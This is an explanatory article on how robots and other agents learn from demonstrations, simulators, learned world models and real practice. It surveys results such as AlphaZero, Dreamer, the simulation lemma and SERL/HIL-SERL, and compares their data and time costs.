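The result requires that the policy apply one rule throughout the task, that the expert's policy be among the candidates, and that the learner see everything the expert's decisions depend on. If the policy needed a separate rule for each of 600 steps, ln N would be 600 times larger and the guarantee would be worthless. A learner copying doctors would fail the last condition if the doctors could see how severe a case was and the learner could not. In practice, neural networks offer far more than a million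 candidates, and test conditions differ from the demonstrations. Khansari and colleagues' door-opening robot still failed in 28% of attempts after about 2,600 demonstrations.

Continuous actions are another difficulty, because a robot's joint velocities never match an expert's exactly and the learner is slightly off at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and the physical system naturally damps small disturbances. Their result applies to offline RL as well as copying. A learner can avoid this growth if the expert's recorded behaviour is varied enough, or if its own policy has an unusual form, such as one that changes abruptly or depends on the past. The more optimistic analysis fits better when the learner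 chooses among a limited number of options, such as the next token in a text.

### Learning to experiment from a record

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that a system trained only on records can still learn to deal with causes. It may be unable to answer a particular causal question from a record, but it can learn how to find such answers and use that strategy later, when it is able to act.

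A fixed record could show how hospitals tested many drugs. In each test, doctors assigned the drug at random, compared the groups, and then used the better option. A learner that imitates this whole procedure could run a trial of a new drug it knows nothing about and work out the drug's effect, even though it never chose an action during training.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment from recorded examples, using small simulated systems of linked variables. In the examples, an expert first changed variables one at a time to see what each affected, then used the findings to raise a target variable as far as possible. An agent trained only to imitate these examples learned to do both. In systems with causal links that had not appeared in training, it experimented, identified the links, and used them. Its choices were closer to those of an ideal experimenter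 than to those predicted by simpler rules based on correlation.

In a harder task, the training examples didn't make clear which property of an object mattered. Adding written explanations to the record helped the agent learn a way of experimenting that also worked in new cases. A language model with 70 billion parameters could also do a version of the task when its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations.

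This evidence is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent learned only the strategy from the record and discovered the new links through its own interventions. The strategy had to be in the record for the agent to learn it, and the expert here was a program that the researchers wrote to experiment well. Human text describes many experiments and their results, so language models can learn from it both how to experiment and many of the findings. They can learn much less from it about questions that nobody has tested.

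Another theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), shows that an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment, whatever kind of data it learned from. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover this model from them.

The method offers the agent a choice of goals. For instance, a robot might have to choose which of two outcomes to aim for: a sticky door opening on at most 30 of its next 100 pulls, or on more than 30. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. The choice is then repeated with different numbers, and if the robot's preference switches at around 40, the door opens on about 40% of pulls. Doing this for every state and action gives a full predictive model of the environment, which becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and its goals become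 longer. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. It does not apply to agents that consider only the next step, which can do well without such a model.

The probability that a door opens when the robot pulls it describes the effect of an intervention. An agent this general must therefore be able to answer many questions about interventions, and by the causal hierarchy theorem it can't have got the answers from observation alone. They could come from its own trials, from records of other people's actions and experiments, or from correct assumptions it started with. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies whichever source the agent used, so it supports the need for a world model but doesn't show that the agent had to build it by trial and error.

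## How much real experience can simulation replace?

An agent with a model of its environment can practise in the model instead of in the world. How much real experience this saves depends largely on the model's accuracy. In board games, the model can be perfect. The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does to the board, so a program that applies them gives a learner the same outcomes as a real board.

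### Learning Go from the rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random weights. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go in much the same way, playing 4.9 million games in three days.

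AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 800 possible continuations. The search produces a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

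(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting results, and the second makes its first guess more like the outcome of the search. A better network then makes the next search better, and so on. Because the same network plays both sides, the opponent is always at the right level.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result of 100 games against a top program |
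|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses (AlphaGo Zero after three days) |

Somebody who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than 1% of the 21 million AlphaZero played in training. By that measure its sample efficiency is very poor, even without counting the 800 continuations it considered before each move. But simulated games can be played in parallel. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips, which did in 34 hours what would have taken a single chip about 19 years. A real robot arm can't speed up in this way. At 15 seconds each, 21 million attempts at opening a door would take one arm ten years.

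Self-play also depends on one player's gain being the other's loss, which isn't true of most of life. In such games, a policy that no opponent can beat doesn't need a model of any particular opponent. A program that negotiates or teaches has to know how people behave, which no set of rules describes.

AlphaZero did not become generally intelligent either. Its learning method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

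### When the simulator is slightly wrong

Outside games and software, a simulator almost always differs from the real system. In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a small error in the simulator can distort its predictions.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a learner discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. The highest possible return is then

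1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is also roughly the number of steps that the learner looks ahead. Let ε be the simulator's error per step, meaning that at each step there is a chance of at most ε that the simulated outcome differs from the real one. The chance that the simulation goes wrong within the learner's horizon is about ε/(1 − γ). Going wrong can change the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the error in the predicted return is at most about

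ε/(1 − γ)².

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward errors matter less. If the simulator's rewards are off by ε at every step, the return is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.001 per step shifts the return by at most 0.1% of the maximum return.

A simulator's mistakes about what happens next matter much more when the learner looks far ahead. The table shows the effect of one mistake per thousand steps.

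| Discount factor, γ | Maximum return | Largest error under the lemma | As a share of the maximum | Share under a tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

With γ = 0.999 the lemma tells us nothing, because the real return could be anywhere from zero to the maximum. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows that the usual bounds are too pessimistic because of how they add up the chances of going wrong. A simulation that has already gone off course can't do so for the first time again. Allowing for this, the largest error as a share of the maximum return is

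γε/(1 − γ + γε),

which gives the last column.

An error this large is possible. For example, a robot might earn one point per step for as long as it works. The real robot never breaks, but the simulated one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking permanently at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the real robot's return is 1,000, and the simulator predicts about 500.

Most errors do far less damage than this, because the learner recovers or the difference doesn't affect the reward. But training makes damaging errors more likely to matter, because searching for the policy with the highest simulated return favours policies whose returns the simulator overestimates.

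Suppose 100 policies would all earn 50 points in reality, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about 10 points. The highest estimate would be about 75 points. With a million policies, it would be about 99. If the simulator overrates some bad policies, training may well pick one of them.

A physics simulator might let a robot's foot sink slightly into the floor, then correct the mistake by pushing the foot out too hard. A policy could learn to use that push to launch the robot forward, which would be useless on a real floor.

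### Training in many wrong simulators

Domain randomisation is a common defence against this problem. Engineers choose a range for each thing they are unsure of, such as friction, weight, motor delay and lighting. At the start of each attempt, the program picks a random value from each range but does not give these values to the policy. Engineers train the policy to achieve a high average return across these versions of the simulator.

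A trick that depends on one particular fault now scores poorly on average. If launching off the floor earns 100 points in one version out of a hundred and nothing in the others, it averages one point, while an ordinary walk that earns 60 in every version averages 60. No version has to match the real world exactly, as long as the policy can cope with the differences.

A policy with some memory can use its first few actions to identify which version of the simulator it is in, for example from how little a door moves when pushed, and then adjust instead of relying on a compromise between versions. It learns how to adapt during training in the simulator, and estimates the real door's stiffness when it first pushes it.

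Xue and colleagues' humanoid robot owed much of its success on unseen doors to randomisation. However, randomisation requires more simulated practice, and ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious. It also covers only the differences that somebody thought of. Randomising the weight and colour of doors doesn't prepare a robot for glass ones if every door in the simulator is opaque.

### Learning the simulator from experience

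A learner can also build its own simulator. It first acts in the environment, perhaps at random, and stores what happens. It then trains a world model to predict the next observation and reward from the recent past and an action. Next it trains its policy on imagined sequences, in which the policy chooses the actions and the model predicts the results. These sequences usually start from a stored situation and run only briefly, so that the model's errors don't build up. Finally the learner tries its new policy in the real environment, adds the results to its store, and repeats the process.

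Going back to the real environment exposes any model faults that the policy has learned to exploit, just as Hy-Q's own attempts exposed its mistaken estimates.

Imagined practice lets an agent work out the consequences of its stored experience and its model's prior, much as a chess player can improve by thinking about a position without playing another game. It adds no new facts about the environment, because everything in an imagined sequence comes from those two sources.

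Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, measured how far this can go with very little experience. They used Atari 100k, a test in which an agent starts from nothing and gets about two hours of play in each of 26 video games. For these experiments the original game counts as the real environment, and the simulation is the agent's learned model of it. The test converts each score to

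(agent − random play)/(human − random play),

so 0 is no better than random play and 1 is as good as the human baseline.

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, and its median was 1.29. The mean is higher because of a few games such as *Breakout*, where the agent did nearly 14 times as well as the human. It beat the human baseline in 15 games and fell short in 11, sometimes by a huge margin:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
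|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 |
| *Demon Attack* | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| *Seaquest* | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| *Freeway* | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person understands this goal at once, but random play never scores. An agent can't learn where the rewards are by practising in a model built from experience without any, which probably explains the score of zero.

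The agent doesn't rely entirely on its model, even in the games it plays well. It uses the model to reassess old experience, because the rewards that followed came from an earlier, worse policy. It relies more on actual rewards when learning from its most recent experience, and early in training, when the model is least accurate.

A method can also learn quickly without using a world model to plan. BBF, an earlier method that makes heavy use of stored experience to train a larger network, averaged 2.25 on the same test. Its median was lower, at 0.92.

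### Diamonds in *Minecraft*

*Minecraft* is a much harder test than an Atari game. To find a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and iron, make better tools, and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of lessons. Every trained agent found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's usual 20 steps per second. Several other algorithms got as far as making an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, but none found a diamond.

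DreamerV3 learned mainly by predicting what it would see next, not from its rewards. This is useful in a game where rewards are rare, because the model can learn from every step even if the policy earns no reward.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own model.

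The researchers then tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. The best of the earlier kinds of agent in the comparison was an imitator built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. VPT, an older OpenAI agent trained on about 270,000 hours of online video, made sticks in 53% of games and seldom got further.

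Practicing inside the world model helped Dreamer 4 do better than a version that had the same model but only imitated the players, and the advantage was larger for harder items. Still, seven diamonds in 1,000 hours is very poor by human standards.

Dreamer 4 couldn't use the real game to find faults in its model, so Hafner and colleagues took two precautions. They penalised the policy for moving too far from the policy learned by imitation. They also trained the model's predictions on a representative sample of play, because a model trained mostly on successes might predict that whatever the agent tried would succeed.

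A person tested Dreamer 4's model itself by playing inside it, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play to stay consistent, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

Another of their experiments helps to separate what a learner gains by watching from what it gains by acting. When they kept the record of the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the records on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. In a second test, the model had action records only for the game's ordinary landscape, but it could predict the effects of actions in two very different landscapes that it had seen only on video. So the model learned most of what it knew about *Minecraft* by watching,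 and needed fairly little action data to learn what the controls did.

A learned simulator is a compressed form of real experience that someone must already have had. Dreamer 4 learned without trial and error of its own, but its simulator was built from recordings of people playing. The recordings total 106 days of play, nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 needed, and the players already knew the game. DreamerV3 also had simpler controls, so the comparison is only rough.

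### Reading the simulator's code

If the environment is a computer program, a learner may be able to read its rules instead of learning them by trial and error. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of games and control tasks. The agent wrote a program to act as the policy, tested it, and revised it. The finished program ran without the language model and had access only to what an ordinary player would see.

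The researchers counted how many environment steps each method needed to reach a set level of performance, including steps from the coding agent's failed attempts. The table compares the coding agent with the faster of two reinforcement learning methods on each task.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| *DoorKey*: find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 400,000 | 1,789 |
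| *FourRooms*: find a goal in a set of rooms | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| *Spread*: move three agents to cover three targets | 166,667 | 2,500 |
| *LunarLander*: land a spacecraft | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| *BipedalWalker*: walk on two legs | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The saving in real experience is very large when a few clear rules can solve the task, and small for walking, which depends on fine adjustments. The coding agent also had no trouble with rare rewards. In *DoorKey*, where the only reward is for reaching the goal, it could read the reward's location in the code before ever receiving one, whereas an agent like EfficientZero V2 has to come across the reward by acting.

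Zhang and colleagues also tested the coding agent with offline data. On six tasks that involve following written instructions in a small grid world, its programs succeeded every time with no demonstrations or practice. The best ordinary method for learning from recordings succeeded 65% of the time with the full set of demonstrations.

Given only 10 recorded runs (10,000 steps) of a simulated running robot, the coding agent wrote a policy that scored 41.0, about the same as those runs. CQL, an offline RL method, scored 40.9 with the same data. With 100 times as much data, CQL reached 49.1 and the coding agent 42.7. On tasks with a robot hand, where knowing the rules of physics doesn't make it easy to work out exact finger movements, simple imitation scored twice as high as the coding agent on average.

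It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from the source code. When the researchers removed the code but still let the agent practise, it did slightly worse on eight of the 16 online tasks, better on three and equally well on five. Most of its advantage on those tasks must therefore come from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and prior knowledge. The tests are well known, so the model may well have read about them in training, and the step counts don't include that reading.

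The code made a much bigger difference when the agent couldn't practise. On recordings of kitchen tasks that included few complete successes, the agent's average score was 41 without the code and 96 with it. The recorded rewards showed only that a task had been completed, and the code made it possible to tell which one. Reading the rules can partly replace trying things out, and vice versa.

The physical world has no source code for an agent to read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could instead read "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, but acknowledge that any mismatch with the real system would make the resulting policies less reliable.

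### A world bigger than any simulator

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think there will always be a mismatch. Their "big world hypothesis", which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains other agents, whose minds are as complicated as the learner's own.

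In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the world itself, which includes details such as the wear in a robot's motors and what the person he is talking to is thinking. He argues that an agent can only have a rough approximation of the world, so it has to keep adjusting that approximation to wherever it is.

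Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the problem as deciding what to take in, keep and discard, because a small agent can't store everything. More memory may not solve it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* treats the agent as part of its environment, which always contains more than the agent, so the agent is limited whatever its capacity.

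The size of the world can't be the only obstacle to simulation. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so AlphaZero was also tiny compared with its environment, yet it learned to play superbly entirely in simulation. It could do this because the rules of Go are short and completely known. Simulation is harder when the rules are long, unknown or changing.

One reply to Sutton and Javed is that a model needs to be accurate only about details that affect the task. A door-opening robot's model has to capture how stiff the hinges are, but it can ignore the grain of the wood. EfficientZero V2 takes advantage of this by predicting a compact summary of the game instead of every pixel. The summary is trained largely to be useful for forecasting rewards and choosing moves.

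The theory partly supports this reply. A second version of the simulation lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* doesn't require the model to be accurate everywhere. It bounds the error using the model's average accuracy in the situations where the data was collected, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A delivery robot can therefore plan safely in corridors it uses every day with a model that is wrong about the rest of the city. But if the new policy takes a short cut through the car park, the guarantee gets weaker. Improving a policy often means going somewhere new, and the learner may not know beforehand which details will matter there.

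*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also discusses a more optimistic possibility, based on the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that models trained on enough varied data converge on the same picture of reality. If so, an agent trained in a rich enough range of simulated worlds might cope with the real one immediately. This is still speculative. Even if the hypothesis is right about the general structure of the world, a robot would still have to find out how stiff a particular hinge is or what a particular person wants.

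Sutton and Javed don't oppose simulation itself. When the interviewer points out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, Javed replies that engineers must have found and fixed gaps between the simulator and the road, probably several times. The cars' policies may have had little real experience, but the engineers had plenty and built it into the simulator. Javed would prefer agents to learn their own models and correct them as they go, because a model that people maintain improves only when someone notices a mistake.

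This suggests weighing the real experience a simulator saves against the real experience needed to build and correct it. That experience may come from engineers, *Minecraft* players or the learner, but many policies can share it. A simulator of a common type of car may save thousands of times as much experience as it required. Javed gives the opposite example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Nobody yet has the expertise to simulate it well, so someone would have to do experiments first, and he thinks the drone might as well do them itself.

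## How do practice, simulation and demonstrations compare on real robots?

Researchers can time how long practice, simulation and demonstrations each take to produce a working policy on a robot. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela et al., 2022) trained robots through real-world practice, without a simulator or demonstrations. *SERL* (Luo, Hu et al., 2024) gave the robot 20 demonstrations before it practised. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which adds a person who corrects the robot during practice.

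Two other papers taught robots to walk entirely in simulation: *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). *SimLauncher* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) started training in simulation and then continued with real practice.

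| System and task | Real practice | Simulated practice | Human demonstrations | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer: walking | 1 hour | None | None | Walked (one run) |
| DayDreamer: moving balls between bins | 8 hours | None | None | 2.5 balls per minute |
| SERL: circuit-board insertion | 20 minutes | None | 20 | 100 of 100 |
| SERL: cable routing | 31 minutes | None | 20 | 100 of 100 |
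| SERL: moving an object between bins | 105 minutes for two policies | None | 20 | 100 of 100 |
| HIL-SERL: 12 tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours each, but 6 for a timing belt | None | 20 to 30 each, usually with corrections | 100 of 100 on each |
| SERL's comparison: imitation only, circuit board | None | None | 100 | About 10% |
| Rudin and colleagues: walking on uneven ground | None | 20 minutes, thousands of robots at once | None | Walked |
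| Seo and colleagues: humanoid walking | None | 15 minutes, thousands of robots at once | None | Walked |
| SimLauncher: three grasping tasks | 20 to 42 minutes each | Pretraining in a copy of the scene | None | 20 of 20 |
| As and colleagues: lifting a cube | About 10 minutes | Pretraining | None | Almost 100% |

All these results come from the researchers who built or trained the systems. The tasks also differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

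### A few hours on the real robot

The four-legged robot in DayDreamer started on its back and practised both on the floor and inside a world model learned from that practice. It could roll over within five minutes, stand about 20 minutes later, and walk after about an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. A standard method without a world model learned only to roll over in the same experiment. But a world model isn't essential for fast learning, since *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports learning to walk in 20 minutes without one.

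SERL's tasks require more precision. Inserting a connector into a circuit board allows less than a millimetre of error. Its learning algorithm takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.

Luo and colleagues compared SERL, which learned from 20 demonstrations plus practice, with a policy that learned only by imitation, from 100 expert demonstrations. That was roughly as much data as SERL had by the time it mastered a task, but SERL succeeded about ten times as often on the circuit board, five times as often with the cable, and 1.7 times as often at moving objects. One likely reason is that expert recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

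HIL-SERL allows a closer comparison because it separates the benefits of the reward from those of human help. During practice, a person can briefly take over the robot with a 3D mouse, and the learner stores the correction alongside its demonstrations. For 10 of the 12 tasks, Luo and colleagues trained a second policy by imitation alone, with the same number of attempts and a similar amount of correction. On the other two tasks, where corrections were impractical, the second policy imitated 50 or 200 demonstrations.

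The imitators succeeded 50% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL always succeeded. The difference was small for clipping a cable into place (95% against 100%) and large for fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys (2% against 100%). More demonstrations did not necessarily help. An imitator flipping an object in a pan succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

HIL-SERL also took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the policies trained by imitation. Its training discounts later successes, which encourages speed. Imitation learning doesn't reward speed, and it copies people's hesitations too.

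### The help behind the minutes

When HIL-SERL learned from practice alone, without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted a memory card 48% of the time, and never assembled a car dashboard.

The robot also needs a way to detect when it has succeeded. For most HIL-SERL tasks, a person spent about five minutes operating the robot to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which were used to train a classifier to give the reward. A policy may learn to produce images that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. SERL can guard against this by repeatedly retraining the classifier, using the situations the policy reaches as examples of failure.

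DayDreamer's reward for walking gave more guidance. It had five parts, which rewarded the robot for holding its body upright, for putting its hips, its shoulders and its knees each in a standing position, and for moving forward. Each part counted only when the robot had satisfied the earlier ones to at least 70%, so the reward guided the robot through standing up in stages.

The task has to be reset before each new attempt. In SERL's bin task, a second policy learned to put the object back, so the 105 minutes cover two policies. In other experiments, a programmed movement or a person did the reset. People also repositioned DayDreamer's walking robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area.

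Much of the safety came from the controller, the program that turns the policy's choices into forces. SERL's policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and the controller adjusts the arm 1,000 times a second. It pulls the arm toward the target like a damped spring, with more force the further away the arm is. So if the policy chose a target inside a solid surface, the arm could press hard enough to bend a connector's pins.

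To prevent this, the controller limits the distance it uses to calculate the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 millimetres, for example, the spring force could never exceed

1,000 × 0.005 = 5 newtons,

about the weight of half a kilogram. The policy can still choose distant targets, so the arm moves quickly through open space. If the engineers had limited the policy's own steps instead, each attempt would have taken far more steps and learning would have been much slower.

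The 20 minutes of training don't include this preparation, but much of it is reusable. Researchers at the University of Washington set up SERL on their own robot in under three hours. After 19 minutes of training, the robot inserted a peg successfully in 100 out of 100 attempts.

### Learning to walk in simulation

Simulation works especially well for walking. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in 20, then transferred both to the physical robot. Seo and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes in 15 minutes, then used the policies on two real robots, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1.

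The simulated robots' combined experience far exceeds the elapsed training time. If 4,000 of them each practised for ten simulated minutes, they would gain about 670 hours of experience in total. DayDreamer's robot probably learned much more per hour of experience, but simulated hours are far easier to collect.

Variety in the simulator matters as well as speed. As and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with either 128 or 8,192 simulated copies, each with different randomised conditions. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained with 128 copies was less stable on the real robot. The policy trained with 8,192 copies transferred so well without real practice that the researchers had to make the simulated training worse, by restricting the walking speeds it covered, to study whether real practice could help.

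### Why a good simulated policy can collapse

As and colleagues found larger gaps between simulation and reality on two other robots. An arm could find a cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, because the simulator did not accurately model contact or camera images. A small race car that parked correctly in simulation often overshot on the real floor, because the model of how its tyres slide was inaccurate.

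Further training on the real robot can destroy skills the policy has already learned. The learning method uses two networks, a policy and a value network that predicts the future reward from each action. The value network learned its predictions in simulation, so some are too high for the real robot. Training then shifts the policy towards the overrated actions. These take the robot into situations where the value network has even less training data and makes worse predictions, a process that As and colleagues call a "downward spiral".

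They analyse it by asking how much an outdated value network can distort an update to the policy. Near the correct values, the distortion is at most about

β × c × qᴹ × e.

Here e is the value network's error when the new data arrive, and q is the fraction of that error left after each update to the network. M is the number of those updates before the policy changes, β is the size of the policy's step, and c is how sensitive the step is to errors.

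If each update removes 10% of the error (q = 0.9), then 90% of the error remains when the policy changes after every update, compared with 12% (0.9²⁰) when it changes after 20 updates. A smaller β reduces the distortion further.

The researchers therefore updated the policy once for every 20 updates to the value network, and in smaller steps. When they updated both networks equally often, as is usual, real practice did not improve any of the three robots.

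They also tried two ways to soften the sudden change in the data. One was to train on an equal mixture of old and new data, then gradually switch to new data alone. The other was to run the simulated policy on the real robot for a few attempts before updating the policy. The four-legged robot and the car lost performance without this preliminary data, but the arm did not need it. With all the precautions, the arm learned to lift the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including the time people spent resetting it.

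Policies that begin with human demonstrations can collapse for the same reason. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability*, avoid passing the value network's errors directly into the policy. Their method samples several possible movements from the current policy, weights each by

exp(Q/η),

and trains the policy to imitate the weighted samples. Q is the movement's predicted value, and η controls how strongly the method favours high values. Because every sample comes from the current policy, the new one stays fairly close to it. After pretraining on demonstrations and up to 50,000 steps of real practice without corrections, it succeeded 96.7% of the time across four tasks involving contact.

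### What is a simulated demonstration worth?

SimLauncher uses simulation to replace the demonstrations that SERL gets from people. Its tasks are putting a banana on a scale, putting toast in a toaster, and lifting a can with a multi-fingered hand. For each task, Wu and colleagues built a digital copy of the scene and trained a policy in it. They used the policy to produce hundreds of simulated demonstrations, then ran it on the real robot until they had 20 real successes.

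When the robot practises, half of its training data come from its own attempts, a quarter from the simulated demonstrations and a quarter from the real ones. At each step, the policy from simulation and the policy in training each output an action, and the robot usually takes the action with the higher predicted value.

The robot reached a 100% success rate in 37.5 minutes with the banana, 41.8 with the toast and 20 with the can. RLPD, the algorithm at the core of SERL, started with 20 human demonstrations instead, and after the same amount of practice it succeeded 20%, 47% and 65% of the time. The times reported for SERL may not hold elsewhere, since much the same method learned more slowly on another team's robot and tasks.

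In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained policies for the banana task purely by imitation, using different numbers of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 20 human | 65% |
| 20 simulated | 45% |
| 50 simulated | 55% |
| 100 simulated | 70% |
| 1,000 simulated | 75% |

It took between 50 and 100 simulated demonstrations to match 20 human ones, so each human demonstration was about as useful as four simulated ones. However, once a simulator has a good policy, it can produce more demonstrations without human help. The gains had nearly levelled off by 1,000 simulated demonstrations, and getting from about 75% to 100% took real practice.

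Wu and colleagues kept the objects and background the same, and people reset the scene and judged success. They acknowledge that their simulator struggles with fast movements, high precision and objects that bend. HIL-SERL's tasks, which include fitting the timing belt and using a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, involve all three.

### Thousands of hours of recordings

A robot foundation model is a large network trained on recordings of many tasks, often from different robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. World-action models also learn to predict what the robot will see next.

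Several models from late 2026 learned from a mixture of robot and human recordings. *UniWAM* (2026) used about 10,000 hours, split almost equally between the two. *Phoenix* (2026) used 39,306 hours, of which 31% were robot demonstrations and 64% were first-person videos. Most of the rest came from people using hand-held grippers. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on human recordings, using 50,000 hours that included movement data. It then needed 50 robot demonstrations for each real task.

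Pretraining on such recordings can make a large difference. *SWAM* (2026) tested a model on real tasks such as stacking cups and folding a towel, and without pretraining on video the model failed every time.

Real-robot recordings seem to help most when conditions change. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) measured the effect of 10,000 hours of recordings on two simulated tests. Without them, the model already scored 94.7% on the standard test, but only 57.2% on a version with changes such as different lighting and camera positions. After one pass through the recordings, it scored 93.7% on the harder version. Each figure comes from a single training run.

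According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the diversity of recordings is more useful than their volume. For π0.5, a model by the company Physical Intelligence, data from other robots and places helped most in unfamiliar homes, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects.

Physical Intelligence added a practice stage to a later model, described in *π∗0.6* (2025). The robot made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and people sometimes stepped in to correct it. A value network estimated whether each action had turned out better or worse than expected. The policy trained on both kinds of action, labelled with these estimates, so it could learn even from failed attempts and the company could then prompt it for the better kind.

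The company reports that practice roughly halved failures and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the harder tasks. These are its own figures for its own model. The robot learned in rounds, collecting a batch of attempts before each retraining. The model could already do the tasks reasonably well, so the result shows that practice can improve a skill learned from recordings, but not that it could replace the recordings.

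### Walking, assembly and housework

Simulation is the best way to teach a robot to walk. The physics of legs on the ground is fairly easy to model, and thousands of simulated robots can fall over without damaging any hardware. A robot can also learn to walk within an hour of real practice, but there is little reason to rely on this unless the simulator is poor.

The evidence for real-world practice is strongest in assembly and other tasks that depend on precise contact, when the robot starts with a few demonstrations. Differences in the amount of data can't easily explain the results of comparisons with imitation, because the researchers gave both methods roughly the same amount. Simulation can reduce human work when the objects are rigid and the scene is easy to copy, as in SimLauncher's tasks with a banana and toast.

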